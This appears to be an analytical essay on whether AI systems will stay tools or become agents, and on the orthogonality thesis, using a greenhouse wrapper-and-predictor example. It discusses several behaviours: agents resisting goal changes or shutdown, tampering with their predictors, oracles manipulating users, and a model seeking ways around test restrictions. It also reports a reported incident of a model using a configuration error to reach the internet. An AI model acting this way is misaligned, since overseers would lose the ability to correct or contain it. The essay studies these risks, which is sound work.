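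Both numbers in this calculation tend to change in ways that make human checking less worthwhile, though. If the program improves to one serious error in 100,000 actions, the check is worth its cost only when an error costs more than $250,000. People who rarely find an error also get worse at looking for them, as do drivers who always follow the navigation system. If the share of errors they catch falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the original threshold of $2,500 rises to $10,000. A company also compares the cost of checking with its own losses, so if an error harms the neighbours, the company has reason to keep the check only if the law or its reputation makes it bear that cost too.

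### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments. Suppose the grower wants to know the temperature at which her seedlings die, to within a hundredth of a degree, and she knows only that it lies in a range of 10 degrees. She needs roughly 1,000 trays if they cool to random temperatures. If she can set the temperature of each tray, she needs only ten, because she can test the middle of the remaining range each time and discard the half that the result rules out.

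Image classifiers also do better if they can concentrate on the informative parts of a picture, spend longer on hard pictures, or request examples of the kinds they confuse. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data collected at random. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, but a robot that can repeat and vary its most promising attempt gets better with practice.

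He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to communicate. It therefore performs as well as the tool where other actions don't help, and better where they do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

This proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have limited budgets. Branwen concedes that the agent's methods are harder to implement, can need much more computing power for training, and may use more or less data. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Barak's forklift comparison depends on the same point, since most of a large model's training is predicting stored data.

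The examples also cover very different kinds of choice. A classifier that decides which part of a photograph to examine isn't acting on the world in any way that worries people. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, started by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself in simulation. This shows that an AI may need to act during training, but not that it has to act outside the simulation or that the finished system can't work as a tool that suggests moves.

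A person can approve each real-world experiment before it is run. Karnofsky answered an early form of this argument by saying that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more data would help, reports what it would collect and why. In the seedling example, this takes ten approvals, and the grower keeps nearly all of the gain. It would be impractical for a robot arm that needs thousands of attempts, each depending on the last. Karnofsky suggests letting the tool skip particular reviews once experience shows that they aren't needed. Each of these changes is sensible, but enough of them turn the tool into an agent.

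### When the best plan includes the tool

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's advice could lead its user to turn it into an agent. The user asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has. Those resources include the tool, which may be better at the job than anything else she owns. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

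Suppose the greenhouse program can still only give advice, and the grower asks how to keep the crop alive in January while she is away. The program estimates a 75 per cent chance of survival if her brother works the switches twice a day, 85 per cent if she buys a thermostat, and 90 per cent if she connects the program to the switches, so it ranks the last plan first. If she wanted the crop dead, it would probably recommend the same plan. The "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading in this case, because the recommendation follows from correct forecasts and needs no desire for independence.

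The grower can read this recommendation and decline. Armstrong worries about plans too complicated for that, in which steps that look harmless turn the tool into an agent as a side effect. The tool might also become so useful that people always follow its advice, which has much the same result.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool's own activity but not what its plan leads to. He also said that the argument certainly holds in a toy example, but that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. Another commenter replied that advanced tools may well be improved versions of earlier tools that hadn't turned themselves into agents. Armstrong answered only that his work on this wasn't ready yet.

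The argument applies only if the tool counts itself among the available resources and can predict what it would do if it were in control. Google Maps does neither, so it will never recommend a self-driving car, but a language model trained on text about AI agents could easily do both. The user can also exclude plans that put the tool in control from the question, as long as she can recognise them.

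### Services and passive software

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the best-known account of a future without a general-purpose agent at its centre. In his model, general intelligence is a large collection of AI services that each do a limited job, including developing new services. One service might forecast frost, another order fuel and a third run the heater overnight, but none would have the objective of keeping the crop alive for years. Branwen summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency and the spread of reinforcement learning.

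Drexler can therefore accept that people are slow and that some services should act on their own. The disagreement is about whether combining services under one broad, lasting objective is worthwhile. Something has to decide which service to call next, and a program that does this in pursuit of a goal is a wrapper. But a business can also connect services through fixed procedures, with people setting the goal at each stage. This is somewhat slower, but the business can test and replace each component separately.

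Both sides cite existing software. Karnofsky wrote that every application he knew of worked essentially as a tool, and commenters on Armstrong's post added repair manuals, contact lists and compilers as examples. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software that talks to them, but other software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker.

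Most of these automatic systems have a narrow objective and few possible actions. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that a thermostat counts as an agent under the traditional definition, which is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Like Bengio and colleagues, the paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if its environment and goals are more complex, if it works out for itself how to reach a goal stated in ordinary language, and if it uses tools or makes plans. Ordinary automation shows that companies remove people from simple loops when doing so is profitable. It is weaker evidence about systems with broad goals and many possible actions, because until recently nobody could build good ones.

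### Is an oracle already an agent?

Genewein and colleagues question whether a pure question-answerer exists, though they accept that high ability without agency is possible in principle. They argue that a language model that answers questions and interacts with a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are its text outputs. It differs from other agents in having less control and a narrower channel for interacting with the world. Even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

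An oracle can have a lot of influence even if its answers are short. One that gives a single yes-or-no answer a day can select one of a trillion plans in 40 days if somebody follows every answer. Its influence is limited more by its readers' willingness to act than by the length of its answers.

But an oracle can influence the world without choosing its answers for their influence. In Wang's terms, the claim about persistent worlds shows that the oracle has something like access to an environment, but not that it controls its own work towards a goal. Whether it also chooses answers to influence its readers depends on how developers trained and selected it, as the bank example showed.

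The claim is right as a warning against treating text as harmless, but it stretches the word "agent". By the same standard, a printed railway timetable has a channel to a persistent world, because passengers act on it. But the timetable doesn't change when passengers behave differently, unless somebody revises it for that reason.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Companies have openly tried to build and sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of AI catastrophe, collects their statements from 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the first agents to "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around "the age of AI agents", and Google announced an agent that learns a task from one demonstration. According to the supplement, users want agents and investors are excited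 about them.

Such statements are good evidence that developers expect agents to be profitable, but weak evidence that agents are already profitable for the firms that use them, since a company has reason to praise what it sells. The expectation alone can explain why developers build agents, though firms will keep buying them only if the results justify the cost.

Agents can also become more independent without anyone deciding to reduce human oversight. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their test environment. A newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. When the earlier models stopped, the user had a chance to step in. The newer model's persistence is useful for long tasks, but it removed that check.

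That September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company first tightened security and blocked internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the internet restriction as a continuing policy.

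*OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, an Italian news report from TecnoAndroid, says that browsing improves agents' abilities a lot, so cutting it off would hold them back. OpenAI therefore kept its agents but replaced the live internet with an offline imitation that has its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board. The agents are supposed to have no way to affect outside systems, but they can still choose what to read and try. In the argument about data, Branwen expects much of the gain to come from those choices.

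The pause shows that a leading company can stop using agents for a while, even though its competitors may not. But it was short, and OpenAI spent it making agents safer to run and showed no sign of returning to tools. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delays to its research. It must value agents highly to accept both in order to continue. But its choice to accept the delays also shows that commercial pressure alone didn't determine what it did.

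By late November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating larger restrictions, either keeping future models inside the laboratories or no longer training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Axios. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models, and OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Keeping a model inside a laboratory wouldn't make it a tool either, since the laboratory could still run it as an agent for its own research.

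Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on a common limit to capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) lists perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a test set, among his suggested measures. A limit based on perplexity alone would restrict the predictor but miss much of what turns it into an agent. Training after the prediction stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage, and a better wrapper doesn't change the model at all. Pachocki's essay recommends combining several measures for this kind of reason, but the companies have not yet reached an agreement.

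## What the construction shows about the orthogonality thesis

Companies give their agents a narrow range of profitable goals, so the agents they sell are little evidence about whether high intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Armstrong approaches the question by supposing that somebody has built an oracle. His argument, which he titles "Oracles show the way", goes like this for a goal G:

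1. People can build a superintelligent oracle, which accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a given decision would lead to.
2. People can build a human-level AI with goal G.
3. This AI can ask the oracle about each of its options and take the one that best achieves G.
4. The AI and the oracle together are a superintelligent agent with goal G.

If the premises hold for almost any G, so does the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong stresses the contrapositive, that if the thesis is false, nobody can build such an oracle. One of the other premises could be false instead, but he defends the second premise separately. He thinks people who can program an AI could give it any goal a human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. For goals outside that range, they could combine two programs. The first would measure progress towards G and threaten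 to erase the second, which would only have to care about its own survival. A gunman could make a hostage walk dogs or solve equations in the same way.

He adds that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them. Anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that this general skill works for only a few goals. Arbital's paperclip example makes this look odd, because if people could work out how to make a lot of paperclips for money, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do the same calculation.

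Denying the orthogonality thesis also has an unwelcome consequence. If every superintelligence ends up with the same few goals whatever its designers do, then its designers can't control it (Armstrong, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, 2012).

### Whether a neutral oracle assumes the conclusion

The first premise assumes that the oracle answers accurately whatever the questioner wants to do with the answer. The premise doesn't mention G, so the argument isn't circular in form. But someone who thinks that great intelligence brings particular goals with it will expect the oracle to have those goals too. Suppose the neighbours of the grower with whitefly depend on her tomatoes, and her wrapper's objective is to kill the crop. An oracle that cared about the neighbours could falsely tell the wrapper that heating the greenhouse with the vent shut would kill the crop.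 The wrapper would then heat the greenhouse and save it.

A critic can therefore reject the first premise for the same reason that he rejects the thesis, but the argument still makes his position harder to defend. It is fairly natural to think that a very wise agent would choose good goals, but he must also hold that no superintelligent system could give a correct forecast about tomatoes to a grower with bad motives, which is a less natural view. The premise doesn't even require a neutral oracle, since one that disapproved of the grower but answered truthfully would be enough.

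Existing systems support the premise on a small scale. When an engineer reverses the chess wrapper so that it plays to lose, the network still returns the same numbers. No one has tried this with a superintelligent system, and LawZero's methods for keeping a predictor neutral are still unproven.

The thesis can also be denied on practical grounds. One reader of the argument supposed that every workable way to build a superintelligence restricts its goals, for example because it has to evolve, or because it starts as a copy of a clever person's mind and then improves itself. Attempts to build an oracle directly might all fail until a superintelligence was available to help. The thesis could then be true as a claim about logical possibility, which is how Bostrom intends it, but false as a claim about what people could build.

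A commenter on the 2012 draft of the paper suggested a reason why goals and intelligence might be connected. An AI might be unable to improve itself beyond some point without "philosophical ability", meaning skill at confusing problems that nobody can state formally, and this ability might lead every agent that has it to the same goal. Armstrong replied that the argument would look just as good with "mathematical ability" instead, and asked what made the connection with goals plausible. The answer was that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and might come to see every goal except pleasure and the avoidance of pain as arbitrary. This mechanism is possible, but it needs a further step to affect an oracle, because an oracle could conclude that only pleasure matters and still report correctly how many paperclips a factory will make.

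### Asking the right questions

Even with a perfect oracle, the combined system may not count as superintelligent. Under the third premise, the human-level AI thinks of the options and the oracle only evaluates them. One reader objected that choosing among simulated actions this way gains very little per calculation. He thought a system doing this with 10⁴⁰ operations a second would still be dumber than a housecat at many tasks.

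A human-level AI would propose much better plans than a random generator, so it might need far fewer questions than the trillion in the 40-decision example. But if the best way to save a crop uses a chemical that nobody has thought of, the AI will never ask about it.

An oracle that can answer "What is the best plan for G?" removes this limit, but if it has goals of its own, they could affect which of several equally good plans it returns. The premises are therefore hard to satisfy together. It is easier to believe that an oracle is neutral if it only forecasts results, but such an oracle provides less of the intelligence that the fourth premise needs.

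The questioner could try to get around this by asking the oracle to predict other people's work, such as "What would a thousand chemists recommend after fifty years of research on this blight?" The oracle doesn't need to have thought of the chemical already. But to answer correctly, it would have to work out what the chemists would discover, so it would still be doing the search.

The AI can choose a plan without understanding it, as long as it understands the predicted result well enough to tell whether G has been achieved. If the description might be misleading, it can ask follow-up questions. In a related argument, Armstrong attaches a committee of human-level AIs to a superintelligence and has them check its actions against G. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is so far ahead that it can trick or seduce any committee. The committee is much better off with an oracle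 that answers truthfully, because the committee can ask whether it is about to make a mistake.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong argues that an ideal agent such as AIXI can have any measurable goal, because a designer can reward the agent for achieving it. In a footnote, he sets aside the question of how to measure a goal. The oracle argument has a similar requirement, since the human-level AI has to judge which predicted result is best for G.

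This is easy for paperclips and fairly easy for seedlings. For a goal such as giving a child a good life, a human-level AI could judge most ordinary futures about as well as a person. It would have more trouble with futures that only a superintelligence could bring about, where the child might live for a thousand years or share her memories with other people. The oracle could describe such a life in any amount of detail without settling whether it was good. The oracle might also describe the world in terms that G doesn't cover, as with the diamond maximiser's atoms.

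The restriction does little to weaken the thesis as a warning, because many dangerous goals are easy to measure. It matters more to anyone who hopes to build an agent with good goals. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed the vault example, wrote in a comment on Arbital that if orthogonality fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. He added that most of the plausible ways for it to fail would be bad news.

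### Whether G is the system's own goal

The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. In the combined system, the oracle has no goal, and the simplest wrapper is a few lines of code that pick the largest number. One could therefore say that G is only an instruction that one part of the system follows.

Under Armstrong's informal test, a system has goal G if it brings about G from many different starting points, even if its parts don't share that goal. He compares his program, which threatens another program, to a company that can pursue its aims through employees who write press releases they don't agree with.

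A harder test is whether the system would keep G if someone tried to change it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the brother who visits the greenhouse in January will change the objective to saving electricity, after which the crop has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. With the same figures as for the off switch, carrying on as usual scores 0.830 and locking the settings scores 0.900, so the wrapper locks the settings. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this tendency to protect the current goal *goal integrity*. It arises because an agent can judge a new goal only by the goal it already has.

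The tendency of agents to preserve their goals has exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

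The greenhouse wrapper protects its objective only if its list of actions includes locking the settings and the predictor can forecast what the system would do with a different objective. If either is missing, anyone can change G and the system won't resist. G is still a final goal in the sense that the system doesn't pursue it for the sake of anything else. If a final goal also has to be something the agent cares about or would endorse on reflection, the construction doesn't supply one. That lack would matter a great deal to whether the system deserves moral consideration, but it wouldn't change what the system does.

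### Moral truths that the wrapper never asks about

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If that is right, a superintelligent oracle might know them. Suppose it knows that the grower ought not to kill a crop her neighbours depend on. Her wrapper queries the oracle only for the crop's chance of survival under each setting, so this knowledge doesn't affect what the system does. Adding the moral question to the wrapper's queries wouldn't help, because the objective doesn't depend on whether an action is right.

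Moral truths therefore don't refute the argument by themselves. Häggström sets out what else a critic needs, and calls the whole package the Moral Realism Tall Order:

- An objectively true morality exists.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it must act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three. For the combined system, the critic also has to explain which part the moral truth would influence. If it leads the oracle to lie or refuse to answer, the first premise is false. If it influences the human-level AI, that AI will abandon G once it has asked the oracle enough questions, so the second premise fails once the two are connected. If the wrapper is a short program that picks the largest number, it is hard to see how a moral truth could influence it.

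The third item on Häggström's list is stronger than it may look. Philosophers call the link between moral judgement and motivation *moral internalism*. In the form Arbital considers most common, a person who calls an action right is, among other things, claiming to be motivated to do it. This allows for a system that makes no moral judgements. The orthogonality thesis conflicts only with what Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", the claim that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. Defenders of this view could say that the oracle doesn't really understand morality, even if it predicts everything people would say about it. But an oracle that lacked only this kind of understanding could forecast the tomatoes just as well.

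Häggström admits that his defence of the thesis is slightly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. This assumes that stable final goals are possible, which contradicts part of the Tall Order. The construction reduces the circularity by describing a way to keep a goal stable. An engineer writes the objective into the wrapper, and nothing the oracle learns can rewrite it. But the construction will persuade only people who accept that the oracle could exist.

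### Intelligence that includes reflecting on goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One is *general intelligence*, something like a human mind but better, which people imagine when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control. The other is *instrumental intelligence*, skill at achieving whatever goal one has, which they mean when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system that greatly exceeded people in every respect should be able to do so too.

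Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent Go program. According to those who warn of AI risk, the program would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. Yet it would apparently never conclude that killing people is bad or that "[s]ome things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

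In the construction, the line between accessible and inaccessible thoughts follows the division between P and U. "I can't win if someone turns me off" is a prediction, so it affects the expected score. "Some things are more important than winning" ranks outcomes, and the wrapper already has a ranking. Another thought listed as inaccessible is that stabbing a person hurts them, so it should be avoided. The oracle can confirm that stabbing hurts, and the wrapper can use that fact to predict how an opponent would react, but the harm itself doesn't lower the score.

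Häggström's reply is similar. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false for the Go program. If the phrase refers to some objective standard, the program can agree that killing everyone violates that standard and still pursue wins at Go.

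Müller and Cannon could answer that the combined system isn't generally intelligent because its ability to reflect is never allowed to guide its actions, just as a minister who never consults her excellent ethics adviser isn't wise. This may well be the right way to use the word "wise", but it doesn't help them much, because they grant that a superintelligent agent with purely instrumental abilities is possible. Whether people could control such an agent depends on whether it could outplan them, and refusing to call it generally intelligent doesn't change that.

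They do doubt that instrumental intelligence could become dangerous without becoming general. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about its power supply. They think the mark of general intelligence is the ability to consider the situation beyond the board, and that a system with this ability should also be able to reconsider its goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

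Müller and Cannon are right about the chess program, whose wrapper lists only legal moves. But the greenhouse system considered disabling its off switch after the grower let it send commands to all the wiring on the property. Its view of the situation widened because it had more possible actions and a predictor that covered them, and its objective stayed the same. Their general also keeps one goal throughout, to win the war.

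Their objection has more force against Armstrong's wrapper, because his questioner is a human-level AI, and humans sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. A simple program would never reconsider G, but it would ask poor questions. A questioner that understands enough to ask good ones might also start to wonder whether G is worth pursuing. The language models in the investment experiment drifted from their assigned goals, which shows that a capable questioner can lose its goal, although they seem to have copied their own past behaviour rather than reached a moral insight.

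### Four conclusions

People sometimes treat the orthogonality thesis as a single claim, but it covers several that need different evidence:

| Claim | Support from the construction |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist | Good, if an accurate oracle can exist and the wrapper can score the goal |
| They cost little more than the predictor | Partial, and much better if the predictor already does the search |
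| Any goal is equally easy | None |
| Training will produce arbitrary goals | None |

Arbital separates a weak form of the thesis, roughly the claim in the first row, from a strong form. In the strong form, an agent with a given goal need not be more complicated or less efficient than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. For example, an agent that wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that somebody pays to make them.

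The construction gives the strong form of the thesis some support, because the objective can be a few lines of code added to a predictor that would work the same way without them. But if the predictor only forecasts results, the wrapper also has to search for actions, which takes more computation.

Christiano doubted the strong form of the thesis because of how an agent might work internally. A large system may have to work constantly to stop its internal processes from spreading for their own sake, and a system with simpler values might need less effort to do this. Some useful methods may work best for goals about the system's own sensory data, and adapting them to goals about the outside world may take a fixed share of the system's resources. He therefore thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high, at least if it covers arbitrarily efficient agents.

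Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether an agent that was 95 per cent as efficient as its rivals would be at a serious disadvantage. Christiano worked out a rough case in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. If each project's productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a 5 per cent handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 to about 48 per cent. He called this regrettable but far from catastrophic. He also warned that people easily convince themselves that a method is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent.

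*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system that has to handle any goal can't take as much advantage of patterns that recur in one kind of task, so full orthogonality is one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency. Meta Motivo, the model that controls a simulated body, scored lower than systems trained separately for each reward, partly because of this kind of trade-off and partly because of the model's size.

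Even under the strong form, some goals are harder than others. Arbital's example of a hopeless goal is to make a cryptographic code, calculated from the state of the entire universe, equal zero as often as possible. No payment would help anyone achieve that. A given predictor also serves some achievable goals better than others. The greenhouse predictor with little data on open vents was fine for saving the crop but poor for killing it.

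The construction doesn't show which goals training will produce, because the engineer writes the objective and the predictor doesn't learn it. In his 2012 draft, Armstrong expected the thesis to matter less in practice as people learned how AIs would work. He wrote that shortly before the first AI, the likely outcomes would be the goals its designers wanted or particular mistakes, even if other goals remained possible in theory. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people concerned about AI risk for often defending the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then going on as if they had shown that it is likely. The criticism is fair wherever someone cites the oracle argument as evidence about what training does, since that evidence has to come from studying trained systems.

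### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and the construction shows why it must. A wrapper with the goal of destroying its oracle can query the oracle for the best way to do it, but the system stays superintelligent only until the plan succeeds.

Some critics think this exception covers almost every goal about the real world. An agent that acts on the world is part of it, so its predictor has to describe the agent too. The agent could then raise its score by tampering with the predictor so that the predictor reports success whatever happens. The critics argue that to prevent this, every workable objective must include keeping the predictor accurate, so designers can't choose the objective freely.

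Whether the wrapper would tamper with the predictor depends on what the objective scores. Suppose that one available action is to turn the heater off and alter the predictor so that it always reports a healthy crop. The wrapper queries the predictor about this action before taking it, while the predictor is still intact and forecasts that a frost would probably kill an unheated crop. If the objective scores the crop, the wrapper turns the heater on. Keeping the predictor accurate also helps the crop, because the wrapper will need good forecasts tomorrow night, so nobody has to add accuracy to the objective. If the objective scores the predictor's later reports instead, the wrapper tampers, just as it painted the camera lens. Self-reference is therefore a problem for some objectives, but the wrapper can still pursue an objective about crops.

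### The obliqueness thesis

A more general objection is that intelligent agents may not separate into beliefs and goals as neatly as the constructed agent does. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't make all agents agree.

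One of her arguments is that an agent's behaviour doesn't show where its beliefs end and its values begin. On the greenhouse's mixed objective, with a 0.4 probability of frost, heating pays 70 on any night, and doing nothing pays 0 on a frosty night and 100 on a mild one. Now double the weight that the predictor gives to frost, which raises its probability to 0.57, and halve every score on frosty nights:

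```
Original:   heat  0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 70 = 70     nothing  0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 100 = 60
Altered:    heat  0.57 × 35 + 0.43 × 70 = 50     nothing  0.57 × 0 + 0.43 × 100 = 43
```

Both expected scores fall by the same proportion, so the wrapper makes the same choice. An observer couldn't tell whether the system estimates the chance of frost correctly, or overestimates it and cares half as much about frosty nights. Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it has little force against the wrapper because an engineer can open the two files and compare the frost forecasts with the weather records.

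Her other arguments concern agents with limited computing power. *Logical induction* is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so their probabilities are partly a free choice, as values are supposed to be. But these probabilities change as the method makes them consistent with everything else. If an agent represented its values in the same way, they would gradually change as it thought more.

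Taylor also points out that people who think more about ethics often change their values, and that an old goal may not translate exactly into a better description of the world. She adds that designs that simply join a predictor to a goal have a history of theoretical problems, because a process inside the predictor that is optimizing for something else can take over.

If this last argument is right, replacing the construction's objective should become harder as predictors improve, because more of the system's values will come from the predictor. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis implies instead that a better predictor should serve a new objective as easily as an old one. Nobody has measured this across a wide range of predictors and goals.

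The claim that agents with almost any goal can exist is less affected. In the comments, Taylor herself says that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, though she is unsure how its distant parts would stay coordinated. She guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean full independence. One commenter put the angle at about 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

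Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes the positions in between more concretely. As an AI revises its goals, they trace a path through the space of possible goals, and the positions differ on how many places such a path could end. If orthogonality holds, it could end almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order it could end in only one place. If there are a moderate number of possible endpoints, designers couldn't choose freely among all goals, but they could try to start the AI near an endpoint they could accept.
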